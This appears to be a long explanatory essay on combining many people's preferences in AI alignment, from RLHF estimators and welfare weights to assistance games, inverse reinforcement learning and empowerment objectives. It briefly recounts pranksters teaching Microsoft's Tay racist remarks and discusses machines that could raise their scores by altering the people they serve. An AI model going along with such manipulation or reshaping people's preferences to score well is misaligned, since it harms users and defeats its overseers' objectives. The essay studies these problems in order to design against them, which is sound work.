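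**Assuming symmetric tastes.** Aouad and colleagues need no information about annotators because they assume that individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. For every person who likes emoji much more than average, another likes them less than average by the same amount. Most people then choose $x$ over $y$ exactly when $x$ has the higher average utility. Their sign estimator therefore looks for scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, ignoring how far apart the two scores are. A company could adopt it by changing one formula in its training.

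The sign estimator was tested on 200 personas, which a language model simulated using real Americans' answers to about 500 survey questions. The personas judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. Both RLHF and the sign estimator describe the average person's preferences as a direction in a space of features. RLHF's direction was 63 degrees from the true one, and the sign estimator's was 41. RLHF's scores disagreed with the true average on 12 per cent of pairs, compared with 8 per cent for the sign estimator's. The sign estimator assumes that tastes are symmetric, and the personas' tastes were not exactly so, which means it tolerates some departure from that assumption. It also did better than a rival method that kept track of which judgments came from the same user.

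Denby's tastes are far from symmetric, and there the sign estimator would choose emoji, as RLHF does. The symmetry assumption is least safe when an answer mildly pleases most people and badly harms a few, which is also when the choice of method matters most.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that people tend to decide faster when they care more. Its drift-diffusion model, a standard tool in psychology, describes a decision as a random walk that drifts towards one option at a speed equal to the difference in utility. The person chooses when the walk reaches a boundary at $+b$ or $-b$. If we ignore the times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry with $\beta = 2b$. The times make the people in Denby who choose plain text stand out, because most of them decide quickly.

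Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together determine the average utility difference, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. The distortion then falls to 1 as the data grow. They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated preferences had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average of the individuals' preferences, whereas ordinary fitting levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. This reduces the angle between the estimate and the average from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6. Ordinary fitting was already accurate on this simple task, so the experiment can't show how much the method would help with chatbot answers. Standard alignment datasets do not yet record response times.

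The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that everyone is equally cautious. This shared boundary provides the common unit for comparing people. Without it, a hasty person who cares little can look like a careful person who cares a lot.

**Estimating each person and choosing the weights.** Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, begin with a separate estimate of each participant's preferences. They write person $n$'s preferences as a list $\theta_n$ of how much that person values each feature of an answer. They then summarise everything the AI does in one list $\psi$, its impact, which records how much of each feature its choices deliver compared with choosing at random. The person's welfare is the product of the two,

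$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi,$$

and the total is $\sum_n w_n U_n$, with weights $w_n$ that the designer picks. Because welfare is a simple sum in these terms, the designer can also set a limit on how much anyone may lose. The best policy under such a limit is the same as the best policy with extra weight on the people it protects.

With equal weights, the AI in Denby would always use plain text. If the designer instead required that nobody lose more than 0.05 compared with a random choice, the AI would use plain text about 73 per cent of the time. If the designer allowed no loss at all, the AI would have to toss a coin, because any departure from an even split harms somebody.

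Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to real choices about kidney allocation, food distribution, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. Both RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare left some of them worse off than random choices would. Limits on harm removed those losses but lowered average welfare, mostly because protecting a few people greatly reduced everyone else's welfare. All of this depends on having the right features and a good estimate of how often each question comes up.

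The result also depends on how the designer scales the individual estimates. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages stakeholders' preferences after scaling each person's list of weights to the same Euclidean length, and notes that one could make each list sum to 1 instead. In an invented example, Ann cares only about how long a transplant patient will live, and Bo cares equally about that and time on the waiting list. If each list sums to 1, their average puts three times as much weight on survival as on waiting. If the lists have the same length, the ratio is about 2.4. A patient who scores one unit higher than another on survival but 2.7 units lower on waiting would get the heart if the lists sum to 1, but not if they have the same length.

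### Writing the objective down

RLHF combines people's preferences through a rule that few of its users chose deliberately. A designer can instead make the social welfare function explicit. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, 2022) describes a 70-billion-parameter language model trained to write statements a divided group could accept. Participants wrote opinions on thousands of moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. They then rated the model's draft statements for agreement and quality. The training objective was the expected approval of the whole group, and a final step ranked the candidate statements.

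More than 70 per cent of the time, participants preferred the resulting statements to those of models that had only received instructions. They preferred them to the best human-written opinions more than 65 per cent of the time. The researchers also secretly left out some members' opinions when producing a statement. Those members were more likely to dissent from it, which suggests that the statements depended on what each person had written and were not just agreeable generalities.

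This design avoids part of the problem in Denby, because the company knows who holds which opinion and asks how strongly each person agrees. It still treats ratings from different people as comparable. Approval of a statement is also a narrow measure of welfare, since someone may agree with a paragraph about taxes and gain nothing from it. The experiment shows that a model can optimise a stated rule for a group when every member takes part, but not everyone in the world can take part.

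### Who compares, and do they tell the truth?

An estimate of the annotators' average is useful only if annotators resemble the people the AI will affect. Rawat notes that a reward model fitted to the pooled choices of unrepresentative contractors does not reflect society's preferences. The 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data are one for every 3.4 million people alive. Such a small share would matter little if the sample were random, but annotators usually choose the work. If Denby's company recruited through a website that reading software couldn't handle, the people harmed by emoji would be missing from its data.

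Pooling comparisons also gives more influence to annotators who make more of them. Someone who makes 1,000 has a hundred times the influence of someone who makes ten. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes a method to correct both problems. It divides each annotator's influence by the number of comparisons they made, then weights annotators by their chance of selection for a representative panel, like a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery. This gives more influence to members of groups that are rare among annotators, but it can't give any to a group with no annotators.

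Annotators who understand how a company will use their choices may also have reason to misreport them. Suppose Denby's company estimates each person's preferences separately and chooses the option with the highest average. If everyone is honest, it chooses plain text. But people who like emoji could pick them every time instead of 85 per cent of the time, and the company would conclude that they cared a great deal. If their estimated preference rose from 0.22 to 1, the average would become $0.7 - 0.3 = +0.4$, and the company would choose emoji. If the company used response times, people would have reason to exaggerate by answering quickly.

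Wojtowicz and colleagues study strategyproof rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. One such rule picks a person at random for each question and follows that person's reported choice. Lying can't help, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and then honesty gets them the option they prefer. The researchers show that ordinary RLHF approaches a rule in this family as annotators' choices become perfectly consistent. Because RLHF counts only which option people choose, it resists exaggeration but also overlooks Denby's minority.

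Picking people at random gives this protection, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total welfare when a few people care intensely and most care a little in the opposite direction. The loss was limited in their four datasets because that pattern did not arise. Those datasets came from people who mostly had little to gain by lying. An annotator has no strong motive to exaggerate a taste for emoji, but a patient's family would have one if their answers helped decide who received a kidney.

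## Can it be inferred from what people do?

A designer might estimate what each person wants from what they do, then add up how fully everyone gets what they want. A family hoping for a kidney can exaggerate its preferences in a survey without consequence, but exaggerating in daily life is harder because people have to live with what they choose. Daily life also provides evidence about far more people, since everybody makes choices and very few people compare chatbot answers for a company.

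Researchers call the first step inverse reinforcement learning, because it starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

### Updating a guess about one person

Suppose a machine watches Ann walk to work. She can take a fast road or a slower path through a park, and the machine considers two hypotheses about her.

| Hypothesis | Reward for the road | Reward for the park | Chance that she takes the park |
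|---|---|---|---|
| Ann wants to save time | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| Ann wants greenery | 1 | 3 | 88% |

The last column assumes, like the Bradley-Terry model, that people usually choose what is better for them but sometimes make mistakes. A person with reward function $R$ takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$, and the table uses $\beta = 1$.

The machine starts with a probability of 0.7 that Ann wants to save time and 0.3 that she wants greenery. When she takes the park, Bayes' rule gives

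$$P(\text{greenery} \mid \text{park}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.88}{0.3 \times 0.88 + 0.7 \times 0.27} \approx 0.58.$$

If she takes the park again the next day, the probability rises to 0.82. But if roadworks had closed the road, she would have been certain to take the park under either hypothesis, and the machine would have learned nothing from her walks. People with few options therefore reveal little about what they want.

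In an assistance game, the machine both watches a person and acts. The two share a reward function, but only the person knows it. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), researchers introduced such games in 2014 as "hidden-goal MDPs" and in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose Ann asks the machine to guide her through an unfamiliar town, where it faces the same choice with the same rewards. After the two walks, it expects 2.64 points from the park and 1.18 from the road, so it would choose the park. There is still an 18 per cent chance that she wants to save time, in which case she would lose 1 point by going through the park. Asking her first is worthwhile if the question lowers her reward by less than 0.18 points. After only one walk, the limit would have been 0.42 points. The machine therefore has a reason to ask when it is unsure, but less reason as it learns what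 she wants.

Ann also has a reason to teach the machine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that her best action depends on what the machine currently believes, because its beliefs affect how it will act. If it believes she is always in a hurry, she might take the park to correct it, even on a day when she would rather take the road. The machine then has to allow for her teaching, or it will misread her.

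The reward in this game is what Ann actually wants, so the machine gains nothing by forging the evidence. It might still gain by changing what she wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences change from one round to the next, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins. It also proves basic limits on learning to assist without that restriction. A machine that advised Ann for years would almost certainly influence her preferences, which the restriction rules out.

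### A model of every person

The obvious extension to many people is a separate preference model for each of them. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, describe a version of this. The group includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also worked on the 2016 paper. Their machine estimates each person's reward function from that person's behaviour, then combines the estimates with a social welfare function $W$ that the designer picks:

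$$R^* = W(R_1, \dots, R_N).$$

The machine is uncertain about every $R_i$, and they prove that it should maximise the average value of $W$ over everything that people might want. If $W$ is a plain sum, this is the same as adding up the best estimates. For other rules, the two can differ considerably. Suppose $W$ is the value the worst-off person gets, and a plan certainly gives Ann 0.5 and gives Bo either 0 or 1 with equal chances. Each gets 0.5 on average, so a machine that used only the averages would calculate $W$ as 0.5. But the worst-off person gets 0 half the time and 0.5 the other half, so the average value of $W$ is 0.25.

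Learning is also harder with several people. Ann gets 0.6 from a beach holiday, 0.4 from a city and nothing from the mountains, while Bo gets nothing from the beach, 0.4 from the city and 0.6 from the mountains. The city has the highest total, 0.8, but it is neither person's favourite. If both always choose their favourite, their choices are the same as if Ann cared only about the beach and Bo only about the mountains, in which case the city would be worth nothing. If Ann were less consistent, with $\beta = 5$, she would choose the city 26 per cent of the time, and the machine could infer that she likes it. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a machine can learn all it needs from watching one perfectly consistent person, but that with several such people its losses can keep growing for as long as it acts. They also assume that each person's utilities add up to 1, which fixes how much each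 person counts.

Hibbard's first proposal used sensors that recognise happiness. A later design, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, models everybody and divides the work between two machines. The first learns a model of the world, including the people in it, but takes no action. It watches many separate helper programs, each of which interacts with only one person, so that no helper learns how society as a whole works. The second machine acts, and it judges a possible future by averaging the ratings, from 0 to 1, that the models of each person give it. Models of parents provide the ratings for young children.

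If the machine asked people as they would be in that future, it could raise its score by altering them. Hibbard therefore has a simulation of each person as they are now explore a simulated future and rate it. This removes the incentive to alter people, but somebody must still decide when to update the simulated people, since real people sometimes change their values for good reasons. Hibbard accepts that there is no rigorous basis for adding the ratings together. Everyone's ratings share a range of 0 to 1, which he compares to the principle of one person, one vote.

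He has the machine question models of people because people describe their own values badly. He cites experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women and researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many readily explained why they had preferred it. But an accurate model of one of these men would produce the same kind of explanation. Using models lets the machine ask far more questions, but it doesn't make the answers more reliable.

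Hibbard was less worried about these problems than about powerful people using AI to dominate everyone else. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he debated both concerns with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, which studied AI safety. Hibbard argued that nearly everyone gives human extinction an extremely low value, so a machine would avoid it under various methods of combining people's values. Muehlhauser replied that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that some would accept a painless extinction to end suffering. He also thought a very literal machine could keep humanity alive in ways nobody wanted.

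Hibbard's argument is good where people overwhelmingly agree, because the weights then hardly matter. It is less helpful on issues like taxes or land, where there is less agreement. It also assumes that the machine has inferred people's values correctly.

### People who know that a machine is learning

In an assistance game with one person, the person usually has no reason to mislead the machine, because both players have the same goal. With several people, the machine pursues the total reward, while each person may pursue their own share. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies the consequences.

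Their main obstacle is a theorem that Allan Gibbard published in 1978. It shows that any strategyproof rule must be a lottery over rules that allow only two possible outcomes and rules that let one person decide. Picking an annotator at random and following that person's choice is one such lottery.

A heating system shows how people could mislead a machine. It lets two housemates control the temperature in turn for a trial week and then keeps the house at the average of what they chose. Ann wants 20 degrees and Bo wants 24. If both are honest, the system settles on 22. Bo can get his 24 by choosing 28 during the trial, since the average of 20 and 28 is 24. Fickinger and colleagues show that this works against a widely used family of learning methods, which match the average features of everyone's demonstrations. With $N$ people, the misleading demonstration is

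$$N \times (\text{what I want}) - (\text{the sum of what the others demonstrated}),$$

or the closest thing to it that the person can do. A computer can find it quickly, so difficulty of calculation is no protection.

Bo would have to live at 28 degrees during the trial, though. If $x_i$ is what person $i$ does in the trial and $g$ is what the machine does afterwards, that person maximises

$$b\,R_i(x_i) + R_i(g),$$

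where $b$ is how much the trial matters compared with what follows. Suppose Bo's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from 24 degrees. If the two periods matter equally, his best choice is 24.8. If the later period matters ten times as much, it is about 26.9. Fickinger and colleagues prove that when rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, nobody has a reason to mislead the machine once $b$ is greater than $M$. In a one-step task, lying then costs at least $b$ and gains at most $M$. They call an arrangement of this kind collegial, because people obtain much of their reward through their own work.

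The result is less reassuring the more machines do. An agent that watched people for a year and then ran their affairs for decades would make $b$ very small. A large population helps, because one person among a thousand barely moves the average and gains little by pretending, but people can coordinate. Fickinger and colleagues cite Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks by sending it huge numbers of extreme messages. The researchers think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences.

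### What people want and how they err

Even with honest people and unlimited observation, there is a deeper difficulty. Ann's walks show that she likes greenery only if she tends to choose what she likes. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a machine could learn without assuming this. They describe a person with two objects, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. A machine that has watched for long enough knows the person's behaviour $\pi$ perfectly, and it has to find a pair for which

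$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Behaviour alone can't identify a person's reward function, because for any reward function there is a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. If Ann always takes the park, her reward function could favour the park or penalise it, depending on how she plans.

| What Ann wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Greenery | She picks what she wants most |
| To avoid greenery | She picks what she wants least |
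| Nothing | She takes the park whatever she wants |
| To make exactly the choices she makes | She picks what she wants most |

All four explanations predict every walk she will ever take. An agent that accepted the first would plant trees for her, but one that accepted the second would cut them down. Modelling her choices as noisy does not help, because changing the sign of both $\beta$ and $R$ in the formula $e^{\beta R(a)}$ leaves every probability the same.

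This goes beyond the missing scale that made it impossible to compare Ann's utilities with Bo's, because it can reverse a person's own ranking, which the missing scale left intact. Observing someone in many different situations resolves some other ambiguities, provided they choose perfectly, but it doesn't resolve this one. Mindermann and Armstrong also apply an earlier result to show that, whatever an agent does, the person might have a reward function for which the agent's loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

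When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Their argument has three steps.

1. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the behaviour itself.
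2. The last two rows of the table need little beyond a description of the behaviour, so they are close to the shortest possible.
3. The pair that we would consider correct must also describe the person's biases in detail, so it is probably longer.

For example, one study found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A correct planner would have to include the different sizes of this effect for chocolate and for wine. The third step is only a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has a very short name. But the argument about the pair with both signs reversed doesn't depend on the conjecture. That pair is only a couple of minus signs longer than the correct one, so a preference for simplicity hardly helps to distinguish them.

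A designer would assume that people don't systematically choose what they dislike, but that doesn't settle subtler cases. A man who buys cigarettes every day may enjoy smoking, or he may want to stop and be unable to. Both explanations are ordinary, and his purchases fit either. An agent that assumed he enjoys smoking would deliver cigarettes to him even if he wanted to stop.

### Can shared psychology supply the missing assumptions?

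People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree, so they must be using assumptions that they can't get from behaviour alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a few simple ones would let a machine infer the rest. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, an online essay by one of the two, suggests that the assumptions come from similar ways of modelling one another that humans have evolved, which it calls an empathy module. When we apply this module to ourselves, we reach much the same conclusions as others reach about us. It also makes us attribute motives to the weather and the stock market, which suggests that it is a product of human evolution rather than pure logic. Aliens who lacked it could therefore misjudge our motives even if they had all our data.

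A commenter thought no special module was necessary, because people can learn what motivation means from a few clear examples, as they learn what a doorknob is. The essay's author objected that doorknobs exist in the world, while motives are interpretations we put on behaviour, and two very different interpretations can fit every physical fact. The commenter replied that a new factory worker can learn what it means for a machine to be "flooping" by watching a colleague use the word, even if nobody defines it. In the same way, aliens who saw enough examples labelled "wants to take a walk" could form a workable idea of wanting.

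The two positions are closer than they look. The commenter agreed that the theorem was correct, and the proposal's labels are normative assumptions supplied by whoever writes them. Such labels seem a practical way to tell a machine that the man who says he wants to stop smoking probably does. Language models have been trained on an enormous number of descriptions of what people want. But the method is most reliable for cases that resemble the examples, and the commenter expected edge cases where even people would not know what to answer. An agent with great power over people's lives would create many new cases of that kind.

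The labels also depend on who provides them. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A machine that served everyone would have to use somebody's judgement about which of a person's choices are mistakes. This is one reason some researchers look for ways to help people without estimating their goals.

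### Adding other people's prospects to a task

A more modest design gives an agent an ordinary task and makes it consider the people it affects. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, start from the worry that a designer who rewards one thing implicitly tells the agent to ignore everything else. Their agent receives its usual reward $r_1$ until it finishes. At the last step it also receives a reward for the state $s'$ in which it leaves the world:

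$$r = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 r_1 & \text{before the last step} \\ \alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 F(s') & \text{at the last step.} \end{cases}$$

The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much weight the agent gives to its own task and to other people. $F$ combines estimates $V(s')$ of the total reward that somebody can expect from $s'$ onwards. The agent gives each possible $V$ a probability $P(V)$. The $V$s may belong to different people or be different guesses about one person. The formula is the same in both cases, so a person who the agent thinks is twice as likely to come along next counts twice as much.

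Alamdari and colleagues compare three versions of $F$ in a small grid with six simulated agents. Each agent comes in through its own entrance, plays with a doll and leaves, losing a point for every step. The first agent to enter decides where to put the doll for the others.

| What $F$ rewards | Formula | Where the first agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
| The average prospect | $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ | As close as possible to most of the agents |
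| The worst prospect | $\min_V V(s')$ | Where the furthest agent has the shortest walk |
| The average, with no credit for improving on the starting state $s_0$ | $\sum_V P(V)\min\big(V(s'), V(s_0)\big)$ | Where it found it |

Without $F$, the first agent takes the doll away. Under the third rule, the doll stays where it is, because moving it would put it further from one of the agents and the rule doesn't count gains to the others. The rule is sensible for a visitor in somebody else's house, but an agent that followed it would have no reason to improve anyone's life.

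In a simulated kitchen, the researchers compared their considerate agent with one that protected only its own ability to do future tasks. After cooking with peanuts, the second agent cleaned the kitchen well enough for its own use, but the next cook had an allergy and couldn't use it. The considerate agent took another step to disinfect the kitchen. The second agent, which was tall, also put the salt on the top shelf, where the next cook, who was shorter, took longer to get it. Both agents preheated the oven for a cook who wanted to bake cookies, which saved that cook two steps.

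The experiments also show that an agent can give another agent's reward too much weight. In a world based on the game Minecraft, two agents need the same key to make boxes. With $\alpha_2 = 0$, the first agent leaves with the key. With a small positive value, it returns the key and loses almost no reward. As $\alpha_2$ rises further, the first agent starts carrying materials for the second, but it loses more reward than the second gains, so their average reward falls. Setting both coefficients to 1, with no discounting, would avoid this because the agent would then maximise the plain sum of the two rewards, but that again requires a common unit.

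The researchers mostly told the agent what the others valued, and say they have not addressed how to get realistic estimates. The other agents also acted only after the first had finished. The same group's *Be Considerate* (2021) extends the approach to others who are also acting, and *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) presents the approach as a way for AI agents to respect people with different values.

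### Separating people's own rewards from their altruism

An agent that does estimate other people's rewards from their behaviour meets a further problem, because people also act out of affection or spite. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each person in a group of $n$ acts on the reward

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k,$$

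where $r_i$ is what the person wants for themselves and $\lambda_i$ is their altruism. A person with $\lambda_i = 0$ ignores everyone else. At 1 they value the others' welfare as much as their own, and at −1 they want to harm the others as much as they want to help themselves.

Suppose Ann and Bo share a garden. Ann cares only about herself, and Bo resents her, with $\lambda = -1$. An agent trying to benefit both could add up the rewards they act on.

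| Plan | Ann's own reward | Bo's own reward | Total of own rewards | Total of the rewards they act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the garden | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 + (4 − 4) = 4 |
| Give it all to Bo | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 + (5 − 0) = 5 |

The agent gives the garden to Bo. In the second total, Ann's reward has a weight of $1 + \lambda_{\text{Bo}}$, which is zero. If Bo had loved her, with $\lambda = 1$, her reward would have counted twice. In a larger group, each person's weight would be 1 plus the average altruism of the others, so people surrounded by goodwill would count for more than people surrounded by hostility. Hibbard foresaw a version of this in his debate with Muehlhauser. Some groups want to subjugate others, and he thought designers might need "semantic surgery" to remove such wishes from the values that an AI combines.

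Villin and Dimitrakakis separate the two parts by observing the same people in different groups. If Bo always stands in front of the cooking pot, he may like standing there or he may want to stop Ann from cooking. If he moves away when he works with someone who has no interest in cooking, the second explanation is more likely. They prove that observing each person in two groups is enough to determine everyone's altruism exactly, and their own rewards up to a constant, provided that the groups behave differently enough. The proof also assumes that everyone's choices are equally random, and this shared $\beta$ again supplies the common unit.

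They tested this in a simulated kitchen where two of three chefs work each shift. All the chefs were slightly antisocial, with $\lambda$ between −0.25 and 0. After learning from 1,000 recordings, an AI took one chef's place and acted with a level of altruism set by the researchers. When the recordings covered all three pairs, the AI affected its human-like partner much as an ideal agent that knew the true rewards would. The error was 0.025, compared with 0.33 for the same method trained on a single pair and 0.45 for an earlier method. When the researchers made the AI that used the earlier method more altruistic, its partner did no better and sometimes did worse. We would expect this from a method that mistakes spite for preference, because an AI that infers that Bo likes a blocked pot will block the pot to please him.

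The model gives each person a single level of altruism towards everyone else, and assumes that people already know what the others want. It therefore can't describe a man who loves his children and hates his neighbours, or the group hatreds that worried Hibbard. It also assumes that people act nearly optimally on their combined rewards. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that an assumption of this sort is unavoidable.

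Researchers have tested these methods only on a very small scale. *AssistanceZero* reports that earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer possible settings for the reward and took place in small grids, with unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has about $10^{400}$ possible goals, but the machine still helps only one person. Fickinger and colleagues used a five-by-six grid with two simulated people to show how people can mislead a machine. The kitchen with three chefs has 3,420 possible states, and Villin and Dimitrakakis left two of their three methods out of that experiment because those methods needed too much computing power.

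## Can an agent benefit people without knowing what they want?

A robot could help someone get down a hallway full of heavy objects by working out where they are going and carrying them there, or by clearing a path and letting them walk. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) use this example to argue for clearing the path, which helps wherever the person is going and avoids the risk of guessing the destination wrong.

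A designer could reward an agent for widening people's options. The agent then wouldn't have to decide which of many possible wishes explains someone's behaviour, but it would still need a way to measure options.

### Empowerment

The usual measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, in which a person sends a message by acting and the later state of the world is what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel,

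$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s),$$

where $A$ is the person's action or sequence of actions, $S'$ is the state some time later, and $I$ is how much the action tells us about that state, in bits. The formula takes the best possible mixture $p(a)$ of actions, so it describes the person's situation and not their habits.

Suppose Ann stands in front of two buttons. If each opens a different door, an observer who sees only the doors can tell which button she pressed, and her empowerment is 1 bit, the most that two actions allow. If both buttons open the same door, it is 0. If each button opens its own door 90 per cent of the time and the other door 10 per cent of the time, it is

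$$1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53.$$

A robot that repaired these faulty buttons would add about 0.47 bits without knowing which room Ann wants to enter.

### Helpers that do not infer goals

Du and colleagues add a person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to an agent's ordinary reward. They tested this in a small grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The helper could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. The researchers compared it with helpers that inferred the goal from the person's movements. With the person trapped in the centre of the grid, 100 trials gave these results:

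| What the helper does | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square in the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The helpers that inferred the person's goal failed when they put a block on that goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no new evidence, and neither moved again. A helper that raised empowerment would have removed the block. But even when this method worked, not knowing what the person wanted made the helper slower than one with a short, correct list of goals.

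Du and colleagues also ran a study with human players, who tried to land a spacecraft in a video game that most people find very hard. Empowerment took too long to compute, so the helper used a rough substitute, simulating random futures and measuring how widely the final states were spread. It learned to keep the craft steady, and players landed successfully more often with its help.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, use a more direct count, training a helper to maximise the number of states that another agent, the leader, can reach within $n$ steps. In one grid, the leader could get an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there, although nobody had told them about the apple.

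For harder tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues measured the leader's choice by the unpredictability of its next move, which takes less computation. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader did about as well with a helper trained on this measure as with one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers trained on the measure protected a leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward did. The researchers suggest this is because the measure gives feedback at every step, while captures happen only occasionally.

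The measure that takes less compute gives its maximum score to a leader with nothing worth doing, because such a leader moves at random and its next move is as unpredictable as possible. But the measure worked in these games because a leader that had many good routes was also hard to predict.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) measure what they call effective empowerment, which is how much a person's actual choices affect the future. Unlike channel capacity, it depends on how the person behaves now. If Ann always presses the left button, her effective empowerment is zero whatever the right button does. Using her current behaviour makes the measure easier to estimate from observation and directs the helper towards things she might do.

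Myers and colleagues also prove that raising effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for people's average reward, provided the helper looks far enough ahead. The proof assumes that people choose noisily but sensibly, that their possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states of the world, and that a person can eventually reach every state. The even spread is a strong assumption, because most people want a few things a great deal and don't care about most of what could happen. In tests, the method beat earlier ones in more complex versions of Du and colleagues' grid, and it also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

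### An objective for a whole population

All of these helpers serve one person or one simulated leader. Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed an objective for a robot that affects many people in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. The robot never forms beliefs about what anyone wants. It needs a model of how the world works, a list of goals each person might have, and a model of what people would do given each goal. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, revises the notation and derives more of the formulas from stated principles.

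**Attaining one goal.** A goal is a set of states that a person might want, such as all the states in which Ann's letter has arrived. If the goal $g$ already holds in state $s$, Ann's capability $C_g(s)$ is 1. Otherwise it is

$$C_g(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big],$$

the average capability in the next state $s'$, reduced slightly by a discount factor $\gamma$ because of the delay. $C_g$ is therefore the chance that Ann would attain the goal if she tried, with later success counting for less. The average allows for her mistakes and for what the robot and other people will do.

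**One person's power.** The next step combines all of a person's possible goals:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^2.$$

If Ann can choose between two goals and be certain of attaining either, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit. If instead one button gives her A or B at random and another gives her C or D, she can pursue four goals, each with a chance of one half. The sum is then $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$ and her power is 0. (Both calculations ignore discounting and any goal that already holds.) Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, since the result always reveals which option she chose. Squaring the chances makes a reliable option worth more than several unreliable ones.

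**Everyone's power now.** The robot combines the individual figures with

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $h$ runs over all the people and $\xi$ sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality. The 2025 paper suggests $\xi = 1$. If Ann has 3 bits and Bo has 1, the sum is $0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625$ and $P$ is about 0.68. If each has 2 bits, the sum is 0.5 and $P$ is 1. The individual figures add up to 4 bits in both cases, but the robot prefers the equal split.

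**Power in the long run.** A final formula combines $P$ over future times and over the different ways events might turn out. It penalises periods of low power and uncertainty about power. The robot then chooses actions with better long-run scores more often, but not always. In one version, it is twice as likely to choose an action that scores one bit higher. Heitzig and Potham avoid strict maximisation because their formulas almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that pushed the score as high as it could might destroy those aspects. The drawback is that the robot sometimes picks actions that score worse under its own model.

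The robot calculates these figures from its model, so it doesn't have to find its own effect in a published statistic. But if the model is wrong, the robot has no statistic to correct it with.

### Which parts the axioms determine

Only some of the choices in the formulas are arbitrary. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* states conditions that each layer should satisfy and proves how far those conditions narrow the possible formulas.

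| Layer | What the axioms force | What the researchers choose |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, $C$ | Capability depends on an average over the next states, possibly on a stretched scale | A plain discounted chance, as the simplest form |
| One person, $I$ | The logarithm of a sum of $C^\zeta$, with $\zeta$ above 1 | $\zeta = 2$ |
| Everyone, $P$ | The formula above, with $\xi$ above 0 | The size of $\xi$ |
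| Time and uncertainty | One of three forms for each | The forms that penalise unevenness over time and uncertainty, and how strongly |

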